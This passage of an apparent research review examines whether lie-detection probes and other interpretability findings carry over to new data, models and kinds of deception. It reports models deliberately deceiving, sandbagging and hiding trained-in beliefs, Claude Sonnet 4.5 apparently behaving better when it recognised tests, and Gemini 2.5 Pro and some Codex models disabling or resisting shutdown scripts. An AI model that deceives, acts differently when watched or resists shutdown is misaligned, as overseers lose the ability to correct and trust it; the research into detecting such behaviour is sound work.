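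The Mahalanobis cosine between two probes is the correlation between their scores on the test data. Suppose a model had only two activations, which were independent and had variances of 100 and 0.01, and two probes had the weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9) / 10 = −0.8, so the probes look almost opposite. Their Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 0.09) / (100 + 0.09) = 0.998, and they would rank texts in almost the same order.

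A straight-line fit on Mahalanobis similarity explained 98% of the variation in transfer between pairs of domains (R² = 0.98), while a fit on cosine similarity explained 56%. Low cosine similarity between truth probes is therefore only weak evidence for separate notions of truth, though earlier studies had treated it as evidence for them.

Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, tested the measure on directions built from role-play and also found it better than the ordinary cosine, though by a smaller margin (R² of 0.67 against 0.41). They note that when the probe for the test domain is nearly perfect, the measure comes close to measuring performance directly. Such a probe's scores almost reproduce the labels, so correlating another probe with it is much like testing that probe on the labels. The measure also requires labelled examples from the test domain to train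 that domain's probe. It therefore helps to explain transfer after the fact, but developers cannot use it to predict how a probe will do on a kind of lie for which there are no examples.

### Chat training and steering

A base model is trained only to predict text, and developers train it further to make a chat model. Ying and colleagues compared the two by training probes on four of the five kinds of truth, leaving out ethical truth, and testing the probes on sycophantic lying. AUROC was 0.74 in the base model and 0.62 in the chat model for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and 0.74 and 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

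They suggest that this change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but they did not test whether it causes the behaviour. For two Qwen models, the difference appeared only with a stronger penalty on large probe weights. The Llama results are still a reason to test transfer again after training a model further, even if the probe is retrained too.

A probe can detect truth along a direction that the model does not use, so Ying and colleagues also steered the 8-billion-parameter Llama along several directions. For each of 1,024 factual questions, they compared the model's log-probabilities for the correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along domain-specific directions increased the difference by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction reduced it by 0.07.

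These effects are small: an increase of 0.05 raises the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%, and steering mostly changed the model's confidence without changing its answer. The questions were also all factual, which favours directions from factual datasets. The direction specific to sycophancy did more harm than the general one. Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be combinations of narrower ones, and that only the narrower ones affect the output. If so, a general direction could be useful for monitoring a model even if it is poor at changing what the model does.

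### Other kinds of lie

A probe may transfer perfectly between subjects if the form of the lie stays the same. *Rift* (2026) reports an AUROC of 1.000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B for all six transfers between three subjects, including geography and science. However, the lies shared a template, so the probe may have recognised the template instead of the deception.

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) covers different kinds of lies. It contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models, divided into seven datasets. A response counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently asserts when it has no reason to lie. Al Zami and colleagues report that, with the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary responses, the benchmark's probes did little better than guessing on most of the datasets.

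Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested probes on four parts of Liars' Bench after training them on 1,000 examples from another dataset, whose lies are inventions, omissions and exaggerations. They used a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters. The table gives the AUROC of a logistic-regression probe at two layers of the model. The last column is for a probe trained on other examples of the same kind of lie. This probe reads the later layer after a follow-up question about whether the response was deceptive.

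| Kind of lie | Earlier layer | Later layer | Trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false about the model, such as that it is human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of the answer to a hazardous question | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

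The last column shows that the activations contained enough information to detect most of these lies. The transferred probe did much worse, and on the final kind of lie it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Neither more complex probes nor sparse autoencoder features helped consistently.

Training on all three types of lie together was never the best option for any of Moustafa and colleagues' four tests. Their training data did not include every kind of lie in the tests, and variety alone did not make up for the missing kinds. Ying and colleagues' joint probe succeeded with training data that included every kind of lie it was tested on.

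In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) examined which training choices most affect a probe's performance. The model receives the same factual statement twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive, and the probe learns to tell the two apart. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the wording of the instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts for 2.5%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the wording accounted for 71.0%.

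They then compared a standard instruction pair with pairs written for 16 types of deception, such as concealment or bluffing, and with other phrasings. Across ten test datasets, the standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, which they chose using separate validation examples, averaged 0.721. Picking the best of the 16 specialised probes for each dataset gave an average of 0.797, but this required knowing the test results. On one dataset, in which models lie under pressure about facts they know, the specialised probe raised AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697.

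Natarajan and colleagues generated a new dataset for each of the 16 types of deception to test whether someone could choose the right probe beforehand. The matching probe beat the standard one on 12 of them, but was among the top three probes on only 8. They advise organisations to train and test a probe for the kind of deception that worries them most. The results support this advice, although the matching probe is not always the best one for its type.

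### Lies that a model learned in training

The lies in most probe training sets come from models that were told to lie. A model might also learn during training to deceive without being told to. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is a woman. One of these models used feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly.

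One probe was trained on instruction pairs. The other used the model's activations as it answered a follow-up question about whether it had lied. On models told to lie, the two probes had median balanced accuracies of 0.85 and 0.81. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged, so random guessing would score 0.5. On the models trained to lie, the figures fell to 0.52 and 0.65.

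AUROC fell less, from 0.91 and 0.87 to 0.75 for both probes. The probes still tended to give lies higher scores than honest answers, but the cutoff Cooney and colleagues set using ordinary responses no longer separated the two well. A good AUROC on a new kind of lie therefore does not mean the old cutoff still works.

The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues prompted the model to hide the user's gender, without training it to, the instruction-pair probe still did badly, so the unfamiliar kind of lie was enough to make it fail. The follow-up probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 in that test, which suggests that the training caused its later failure.

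Cooney and colleagues also question whether some earlier test models were lying at all. One model, supposedly trained to believe that the user was female, assumed a male user 23% of the time in new situations. If a model has only learned to repeat a denial, it has no contrary belief for a probe to detect, so a low score does not indicate a flaw in the probe. They checked their own models' beliefs by reading the written reasoning and, for some models, by testing behaviour in new situations. They acknowledge that this evidence is not conclusive.

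### Probes trained only on honest answers

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a simple game to show that a probe's AUROC can fall far below 0.5 on lies even when the model has not hidden the truth or stopped representing it. The prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite.

If a probe is trained only on conversations with allies, the true value always matches the answer the model is supposed to give, so the data cannot show which of them the probe has learned. In conversations with rivals the two are always opposite, so a probe that has learned the expected answer will rank those cases backwards, even if the activations still contain the truth. In these cases, its AUROC for the expected answer is exactly 1 minus its AUROC for the truth. Ying and colleagues' ordinary statements are similarly ambiguous because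 the true statement is also the one the user wants. The expectation-inverted data separate the two.

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to play this game until it gave rivals a false answer every time. At the final layer, probes trained only on ally conversations had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true value in rival conversations, while probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. The probes trained on both had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of separating truth from the expected answer, but it does show that the activations still contained the true value.

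The reversal did not occur in two other models, which learned to give every rival the same answer regardless of the true value. The ally-only probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for these models.

Retraining a probe can also make the model appear to have changed. Jayabahu instructed Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals, using 14 different wordings. When a separate probe was trained for each wording, only on ally conversations, AUROC on rival conversations ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained on another wording and left unchanged, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. For one wording, both probes were perfect on ally conversations, but on rival conversations the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one scored 0.986, so a test on honest answers could not have shown which to trust.

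Training on both kinds of conversation had mixed results on unseen data. In a harder version of the game, the model had to work out the secret value by comparing two quantities. A probe trained on two templates of this version scored 0.93 to 0.98 on two new templates in the model's later layers. But a probe trained on the original game, where the prompt states the value, scored as low as 0.282 on the harder version. In the original game, the probe may only have been reading a stored copy of the prompt. The remedy also needs labelled examples of deception, which a developer may not have if nobody has yet caught the model lying.

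### Choosing a better part of the activations

If the activations contain directions that transfer, a probe might do better using only those. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried this with Llama-3.1-8B. They trained probes on deception in role-play and tested them on three other datasets. In two, the model conceals insider trading, either in a report or when questioned, and in the third it deliberately does badly on a test (sandbagging).

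They first described the role-play activations by their 100 main principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. They then searched for a small set of components on which a probe trained on role-play would transfer well. This search used labels from the test domain, so it shows only what is possible. To choose components without those labels, they had a language model read the highest- and lowest-scoring texts on each component, describe the contrast, and rate how well it would generalise. They kept the 19 components with the highest rating.

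| Test data | All activations | 19 components chosen from descriptions | Components chosen with test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

Descriptions alone closed 78% of the gap on the insider-trading reports and 25% on sandbagging. On the remaining dataset, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, which left little to gain. Choosing the components that the ordinary probe relied on most gave no better transfer than using all the activations. The method helped on unseen data, but Yoo and Skapars tested it on only one model and one source of training data.

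Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, instead found their components by having Llama-3.2-3B play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker. They averaged the activations for each character and took the principal components of these averages. A probe then received only a response's position on the first three components, in place of thousands of activations. Across five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets, this improved transfer for most pairs, though some probes did worse on their own dataset. The results were similar on an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

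Al Zami and colleagues tested the idea on larger models. On Llama-3.3-70B, a probe using the three persona components had an average AUROC of 0.639 on datasets it wasn't trained on, compared with 0.732 for a probe using all the activations. The difference between the average deceptive and honest characters scored 0.832 and needed no probe training beyond choosing its sign and scale. But this direction scored only 0.593 on denials of hazardous knowledge, so they added ten characters who either deny knowledge or honestly state what they know. The average then rose to 0.916.

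Much of the improvement came from the wording of the denials. Llama wrote exactly "I do not know the answer" in 190 responses. It did know the answer in 78 of these and did not in the other 112. On these responses, the expanded persona direction scored 0.721, within the range that Al Zami and colleagues obtained from random directions, which extended to 0.733. There was therefore little sign that the persona direction separated the false denials from the true ones. The overall gain from adding the ten characters was also no larger than random additions could produce.

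They therefore built a knowledge direction. They asked the model 60 questions that it could answer and 60 that nobody could, and wrote the same denials into its replies to both. The direction was the difference between the two groups' average activations, so it could not depend on the wording of the replies. The table shows how much better the expanded persona direction transferred than ordinary single-dataset probes, and how well the knowledge direction separated lies from honest denials with the same wording.

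| Model | Persona direction's lead in transfer | Knowledge direction, same wording | Top of the range for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.184 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −0.106 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +0.094 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.175 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The persona direction failed on Qwen, even after a prompt change made Qwen stay in character much more often. The knowledge direction worked on Llama and Mistral, and narrowly on Qwen. It did not work on Gemma, though that test had only 34 lies and matched only the opening sentence of each reply. The lies and honest denials also answered different questions, so the direction may partly reflect the questions rather than what the model knows. An ordinary probe at the same layer did about as well on Llama's identical sentences, with an AUROC of 0.779.

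When Llama lied under prompts not used in the design, the persona direction scored 0.977, an ordinary probe 0.971 and the knowledge direction 0.899, so the persona direction no longer had an advantage over ordinary probes. All these figures measure how well a method ranks lies above honest answers, and detecting lies with few false alarms was harder. With a cutoff that flagged 1% of honest answers on each of Llama's benchmark datasets, the persona direction caught 47% of the lies on average and the ordinary probe 32%.

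Al Zami and colleagues also applied their methods to data from a lie-detection competition, using a procedure they had fixed in advance. On the eight datasets they could use, the persona direction averaged 0.705, which would have ranked 11th among 30 entries. The sum of the persona and knowledge directions averaged 0.657, which would have ranked 16th. An ordinary probe trained on instruction pairs averaged 0.784 and would have ranked 5th. The leading entries used more active methods, such as asking the suspected model to judge its own transcript.

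## Why a finding on one dataset may not hold on another

An explanation that worked on one dataset can fail on another for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy. The restaurant classifier that seemed to rely on "behavior" in a film review can illustrate four of them.

| What went wrong | In the film review | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model relies on a bad cue in the new domain | The classifier really did use "behavior" | Reword the review and see which changes affect the prediction |
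| The explanation misdescribes the model | The classifier used "funny", but the method highlighted "behavior" | The same rewording |
| The test misleads | The highlight is right, but the classifier reacts oddly to a review with a word missing | Remove words in another way, or train the classifier on incomplete texts too |
| The reader misinterprets the explanation | The editor takes the highlight to mean that behaviour matters in film reviews generally | Ask the editor to predict what the classifier will do with other reviews |

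Suppose a researcher changes "bad behavior" to "bad weather" and reruns the classifier, then restores the sentence, changes "funny" to "dull" and runs it again. If only replacing "behavior" affects the classifier's confidence, the highlight was faithful and the classifier needs retraining. If only replacing "funny" affects it, the classifier may be fine and the developer needs a better explanation method. If neither replacement affects it, the classifier may have several cues, each sufficient on its own, and the researcher has to change more than one word at a time.

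### Texts with missing words

Most faithfulness scores come from testing a model on texts with words removed, even when it was trained only on complete texts. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) illustrate the problem with an extreme case in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. A developer trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then measures each word's importance by replacing it with BERT's mask token. All the masked inputs are then identical, so every score depends on the model's confidence for that one input.

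The mask never occurred in the training data for this task, so the model's confidence that the mask is positive depends largely on its random starting weights and training settings. If the model is 0.99 confident that "great" is positive and 0.90 confident that the mask is, the importance of "great" is the difference, 0.09. If another training run makes it 0.10 confident about the mask, the importance is 0.89, although both models are equally confident about "great".

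An older objection to tests that replace words in the input is that nobody can tell whether performance dropped because information was lost or because the input was strange. Hase and colleagues find this insufficient, because for a single trained model, replacing the words did cause the drop. They object instead that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data, when it also reflects chance. They call such explanations "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg.

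To measure the effect of the removal method, researchers removed the same randomly chosen words in five ways. For ten BERT models trained on SST, setting the words' numerical representations to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than replacing the words with the mask token. The missing information was the same, so the difference came from the method of removal.

To fix this, they add an incomplete copy of each text to the training data, with the same label and between 5% and 50% of the original tokens. Averaged over six datasets, this lowered accuracy on complete texts by only 0.7 points. Accuracy on incomplete texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the way the words were removed then made little difference.

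Explanation scores also fell. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, explanations found by random search had a comprehensiveness of 55.8 out of 100 for ordinary models and 31.6 for the retrained ones. Hase and colleagues conclude that high scores are easier to find when the model reacts erratically to incomplete texts. That may also be why random highlights often scored better on unfamiliar reviews than on familiar ones. But part of the fall could reflect a change in how the models read, because training on incomplete texts may have taught them to use more of each passage, so that losing a few words really did matter less.

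A researcher who cannot retrain the model can at least repeat the test with a different way of removing the highlighted text. If the explanation method no longer outperforms random highlights, its original lead was weak evidence of faithfulness.

### Sound explanations that people misread

*Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) sorts failures by whether they arise in the system or in the user. On the system's side, the prediction may be wrong, the explanation may be unfaithful, or several explanations may contradict one another. On the user's side, an explanation may answer a question the user did not ask, or conflict with what an expert already knows. A user may also draw the wrong conclusion because of a cognitive bias, such as finding longer explanations more plausible.

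Contradictory explanations can make an explanation method look unreliable even when it is working correctly. A classifier's behaviour may change abruptly between two similar reviews, in which case faithful highlights should be very different too. LIME and SHAP can also disagree about a single review when both work as designed, because they make different assumptions. Some researchers have responded by training new models on which the two agree. Bove and colleagues find this surprising, since explanation methods are meant to provide insight into the model.

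A model may surprise an expert because it has a fault or because it has found something the expert did not know. The expert may also reject a correct prediction because the reasons look wrong. This seems especially likely in a new domain, where a model may use cues that made sense only in the old one.

Bove and colleagues advise developers to check faithfulness first, because this doesn't require users. They treat gradient methods as faithful by design because these methods simply calculate a formula, but a correctly calculated gradient may not identify the words a model relied on. In Basu and Chakraborty's tests, the words selected by a gradient method often preserved the model's prediction less well than random words did.

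### Two properties that always occur together

Sometimes the original data could not have supported the finding, and new data only reveal this. Suppose a model's activations for a restaurant review contain just two numbers, the sentiment *s* (+1 for positive, −1 for negative) and the topic *t* (+1 for food, −1 for service). In the training data, every review of the food is positive and every review of the service is negative, so *s* = *t*.

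A sentiment probe computes *w*₁*s* + *w*₂*t* and predicts "positive" if the result is above zero. The table shows how three such probes behave on new data where customers praise the service and complain about the food, so that *s* = −*t*.

| Weights (*w*₁, *w*₂) | Score on training data | Score on new data | AUROC on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | *s* | *s* | 1 |
| (0, 1) | *s* | −*s* | 0 |
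| (0.5, 0.5) | *s* | 0 | 0.5 |

The three probes give identical scores on every training review and would do so on any further reviews from the same source, so the usual test on held-out examples could not separate them. In general, the score is (*w*₁ + *w*₂)*s* on the old data and (*w*₁ − *w*₂)*s* on the new. A probe therefore works on the old data as long as the sum of its weights is positive, but it works on the new data only if *w*₁ is larger than *w*₂.

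Common ways of training a probe would give equal weights. The average positive review has activations (1, 1) and the average negative one has (−1, −1), so subtracting the negative average from the positive one gives weights of (2, 2). A penalty on large weights also leads to equal weights, (0.5, 0.5), because their squares add up to 0.5, while those of the other two probes add up to 1. The resulting probe classifies every training review correctly but is useless on the new data.

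The probe that reads only the topic shows how transfer can be worse than guessing. Suppose topic and sentiment match in a share *q* of the new reviews, and that *q* is the same for positive and negative ones. A random positive review outranks a random negative one if both match, which has probability *q*². They tie if exactly one matches, which has probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). A tie counts as half, so:

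AUROC = *q*² + *q*(1 − *q*) = *q*

If topic and sentiment were unrelated in the new data, the probe would score 0.5, and if they matched in only 28% of reviews, it would score 0.28. The deception probe that scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements may have failed in a similar way, by detecting a feature whose relation to the labels was partly reversed in those statements.

A score far below 0.5 suggests that the probe has detected a real cue that is now linked to the label in the opposite direction. Reversing the probe's output would raise its score on the new data but sharply lower it on the old. A score near 0.5 is harder to interpret, because the probe's cue may be irrelevant or missing in the new data, or two cues may cancel out.

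A few training reviews that praised the service or criticised the food would be enough to show which probe detects sentiment, but not what the model itself uses. If the model bases its answers on the topic, it will misclassify the new reviews, and an explanation that cites the topic will be faithful. To find out, a researcher has to change *t* in the activations while keeping *s* fixed, and see whether the model's answer changes.

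### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues argue that many findings fail to generalise because researchers claim more than their evidence supports. They classify evidence using a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The table shows how this hierarchy applies to their refusal example.

| Kind of evidence | Question | What the answer can support | What it cannot support |
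|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations at a layer predict refusal? | An observer can read refusal from this layer | The model uses this layer to decide |
| Intervention | Does replacing the activations change how often the model refuses? | The replacement affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the only mechanism, or it will work on new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | For one prompt that got past the model's refusals, what change would have made it refuse? | This change would have worked on this prompt | It would work on other prompts |

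Activations may predict refusal without affecting it if something else represented in an earlier layer influences both. Joshi and colleagues cite probes that could identify parts of speech from BERT's activations with more than 97% accuracy. When other researchers removed the information such probes used, BERT's ability to predict words hardly changed.

To explain counterfactuals, Joshi and colleagues imagine a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask what it would have written if layer 5 had contained the activations for "The Colosseum is in". In Pearl's theory, a researcher first infers what else determined the original output, then changes layer 5, and finally works out the result with those other factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues say that activation patching, which overwrites activations with those from another prompt, does only the second of these steps.

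This seems too strict if the model always gives the same output for the same prompt, because rerunning the prompt with only layer 5 overwritten then holds the other factors fixed. Joshi and colleagues themselves list the conditions under which patching gives the counterfactual answer as an open question. Even if patching does give it, the answer applies to only one prompt.

They also ask researchers to specify an estimand, the quantity that would answer their question, and to check whether it is identifiable, meaning that the available evidence is enough to determine it. In the restaurant example, the training reviews determine *w*₁ + *w*₂, because a different sum would give different scores. But success with the new reviews depends on *w*₁ − *w*₂, which the training reviews do not determine. All pairs of weights with the same sum form an equivalence class, a set of possibilities that nobody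 can tell apart using the available data.

The same problem affects a type of sparse autoencoder that learns from pairs of texts that differ in some concepts. Under certain assumptions, it provably recovers the concepts that vary, but it cannot separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together. The BERT neuron whose apparent meaning changed with the corpus is a related case, since sentences from one corpus were compatible with several names for the neuron.

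If intervening on a circuit changes the model's answers, the circuit can affect them, but another circuit might have the same effect. Researchers therefore need to search for alternatives before calling it "the circuit" for a task.

Joshi and colleagues tried to measure how often published claims go beyond their evidence. A language model, with some human oversight, classified 186 claims from 50 papers. The wording of 53.5% of the claims could suggest a stronger conclusion than the method supports. When seven language models classified the same claims from fixed instructions, the figure ranged from 34% to 66%.

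The result depends heavily on how words such as "encodes" are interpreted. The classification instructions treat "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but the paper's own checklist for researchers treats it as an association. The result is therefore better evidence that the vocabulary is unsettled than that the findings are unreliable, and Joshi and colleagues warn against concluding that they are unreliable. In the checklist, they also make a simpler request that bears directly on new data. They ask researchers to state what a finding applies to and where it stops, for example English subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small.

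### Predicting an effect on new data

The theory of transportability, developed by Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, concerns when a causal effect measured in one setting can be applied to another. Suppose that adding a direction to a model's activations raises its refusal rate by 40 percentage points for direct harmful requests and by 5 points for requests hidden in role-play. If 90% of the test prompts are direct, the average effect is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 5 = 36.5 points. If only 20% of users' harmful prompts are direct, it is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 5 = 12 points. In general:

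effect on new data = sum over kinds of prompt of (share of that kind in the new data × effect for that kind)

With this calculation, a developer could learn before releasing a model that a successful intervention will do little for its users. The calculation is reliable only if the effect for each kind of prompt stays the same and the researcher has divided the prompts in a way that captures the differences that matter. It cannot estimate the effect on a type of jailbreak that nobody has tested.

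Joshi and colleagues hope such reasoning will let researchers predict where an edit to a model will work before they make it. Edits to a model's knowledge, for instance, often fail when someone rephrases the question. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether their framework predicts failures in advance.

### Judging methods by what they achieve

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a different safeguard. They recommend that researchers pick a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI (a "North Star"), find a measurable task on current models that tracks progress towards it (a proxy task), and use the simplest method that works on that task.

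The main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, apparently because it had got better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

Subtracting the direction might have caused the misbehaviour instead of revealing it, because the direction might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour. Nanda and colleagues mention this possibility but doubt it applies here. The same problem arose with sentiment and topic. The 8% figure can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because either would produce an increase.

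They came to favour proxy tasks partly because of their work on sparse autoencoders. For months they measured how well the features reconstructed activations, but learned little about whether the features were useful. They learned more from testing probes on harmful requests, where the results contradicted their prediction that the features would transfer better.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. In their view, the feature probes failed predictably, because the training data had not determined which features should generalise. But they offered this diagnosis after the results were known, while the DeepMind team's experiment tested a prediction that could have proved wrong.

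Nanda and colleagues partly anticipated this criticism in their pragmatic proposal. They warn that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by catching only models that write "I should lie now", and still miss strategic deception. They advise researchers to look for such weaknesses and to test on a different kind of data. They also accept any prediction about what an intervention will do as a proxy task, and such predictions can be the kind of evidence Joshi and colleagues want.

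*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the proposal, objects that the proposal does not explain how researchers would notice that a proxy task no longer tracks their goal. Different test data will reveal this only if they differ in the right way, and to choose them, researchers need some idea of what else the method might be detecting. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao defends the more demanding aim of fully understanding networks, partly because this would make it easier to find out what is actually happening.

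When researchers have labelled examples from the domain where they will use a method, testing it on those examples is more convincing than a theoretical argument that it should transfer. The causal approach is more useful when no such examples exist, as with lies that nobody has yet caught. Any claim about those cases rests on assumptions, and naming the estimand and the alternatives at least makes them explicit.

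In one of its own studies, the DeepMind team used a quick, simple test to investigate why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. After reading the model's written reasoning, the researchers suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied. Palisade, another research group, found that some Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this clarification, so the explanation may be right for Gemini but not hold for other models.

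### The same component in another model

Developers often replace their models, so a finding may have to hold for a new model as well as for new text. Trott distinguishes five ways a component of one model might correspond to a component of another. The two might perform the same function, emerge at the same point in training, occupy similar positions, connect to other components in similar ways, or correspond to similar regions in the space of possible weights.

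Trott tested timing and position using attention heads that attend to the preceding token. For a sentence of *n* tokens, where *A*(*i*, *i* − 1) is the attention from token *i* to the one before it, a head's score is:

*R* = (1 / (*n* − 1)) × sum of *A*(*i*, *i* − 1) for *i* = 2 to *n*

The study covered four sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size had nine versions trained on the same data from different random seeds, which set the starting weights among other things. In all four sizes, strong attention to the preceding token tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. In larger models, it emerged slightly earlier and peaked higher. Its growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between versions of the same size and 0.95 between different sizes.

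The position of the strongest heads was less consistent. In the smallest model, they tended to appear in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Across model sizes, there was only some evidence of a peak in the middle layers.

The correlations are less impressive than they look, because any two curves that start low and rise once at a similar time will be strongly correlated. The models also shared a design and training data, and attending to the preceding token is about the simplest behaviour a component can have. Trott chose this easy case deliberately, reasoning that if findings do not carry over here, they are unlikely to elsewhere. The heads behaved consistently across the study's ten texts, but all ten were English stories.

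Trott thinks two components must at least have the same function to count as the same, but the experiment did not test this. It measured where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's output. Two heads could have similar attention patterns and still affect predictions differently.

Automated tools could soon find the components of each new model from scratch, which might remove the need to generalise from old models. Trott argues that researchers would still need a way to describe how models resemble each other. For now, if a developer retrains a model from a new random seed, researchers cannot assume that an attention head will be in the same place, and have to locate it again before testing what it does on new text.

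## Who explanations are for, and which methods other fields adopt

An explanation that stays faithful on new text can still be useless to its reader. Researchers have mostly approached this problem by asking who will read an explanation and what they need it for.

### Roles and knowledge

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argued that anyone asking whether a system is interpretable should also ask to whom. They assigned the people around a machine-learning system to six roles. When a bank uses a model to assess loan applications, creators build the model, operators are the staff who enter applicants' details, and executors are the senior staff who decide how to act on the result. The applicant is the decision-subject, earlier borrowers whose records trained the model are data-subjects, and a financial regulator is an examiner.

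These people's aims can conflict. A rejected applicant may want to know how to get a better risk score, while the bank may worry that applicants who know this will game the system. An examiner investigating an old decision needs the explanation that applied at the time, so the bank must either store it or be able to reproduce it exactly. Tomsett and colleagues point out that this could be very costly if the model keeps changing.

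*Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) reports on a day-long workshop on such questions that researchers held in 2020 with the Partnership on AI, which brings together technology companies, civil society groups and universities. The 33 participants included 15 machine-learning developers, 9 policymakers, 6 legal experts and 3 designers. Every definition of explainability they proposed mentioned stakeholders and the context of use. Bhatt and colleagues found that, in practice, developers were using explanations to debug their own models, and few explanations reached regulators or the public.

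One of the workshop's examples shows how an audience can change the data by acting on an explanation. A model predicts that a patient is at high risk, and the explanation attributes this mainly to the patient's weight. The patient loses weight but still has high blood pressure, which the model does not account for, so it underestimates the risk. If doctors make weight loss a standard response, there will be many such patients, and the model will become less accurate. A developer who knows how people will act on an explanation can therefore anticipate some changes in the data.

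Roles are a rough guide to what people need. Tomsett and colleagues themselves debated whether the doctor or the patient is the executor when a model suggests a treatment. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) distinguishes model builders, breakers and consumers. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) objects that "consumers" could mean both doctors and patients, who know very different amounts about medicine. It also objects that such schemes treat debugging as a need of developers, although an auditor or an activist may want to find a model's errors too.

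Suresh and colleagues propose describing what people know separately from what they need. Knowledge can be formal (learned from textbooks), instrumental (knowing how to use tools) or personal (gained from experience), and it can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider social setting. A doctor may have all three kinds of medical knowledge but no formal knowledge of machine learning.

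Under needs, they list seven objectives, such as improving a model, complying with regulations, justifying a decision and contesting one. Five narrower tasks serve these objectives, and one task can serve several. For example, both a doctor deciding whether to follow a prediction and a patient disputing it may need to judge how reliable it is. The list helps to identify what an explanation is for, but not whether it is faithful to the model, because all five tasks are about understanding the model rather than checking the explanation.

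### Calderon and Reichart's account

The fullest treatment for language models is a survey by Calderon and Reichart, first released in 2024 and published in April 2025 in the proceedings of NAACL, a major NLP conference. They define an interpretability method as any approach that extracts insights into a mechanism of an NLP system. A mechanism is a process that connects two states of the system, such as the input text and the final answer, or the activations at two successive layers. To explain a mechanism, someone must also communicate these insights to stakeholders in terms they understand.

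By this definition, calculating SHAP values for a film review is only an interpretability method. It becomes part of an explanation when someone shows the values to a reader and says how to interpret them. The definition is deliberately broad because a regulator, for example, may only need to know whether a model performs equally well for two groups. A comparison of its scores can show this without revealing why the model made any particular decision.

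Calderon and Reichart then distinguish four perspectives on why people need interpretability.

| Perspective | Purpose | Main stakeholders | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Building better models | Developers | Finding out why a model fails and correcting it |
| Business | Better decisions, legal compliance and trust | Businesses, regulators and end-users | Checking that a credit model obeys laws against discrimination |
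| Scientific | Learning about people and language | Researchers in other fields | Identifying boredom as a risk factor for suicidal thoughts from Facebook posts |
| Social | Fairness, ethics and safety | Society at large | Checking whether a model has absorbed prejudices from its training data |

The perspectives overlap, since making a model fairer may also make it better and increase customers' trust in it. In practice, they help in choosing between methods, and Calderon and Reichart discuss several properties that the choice depends on.

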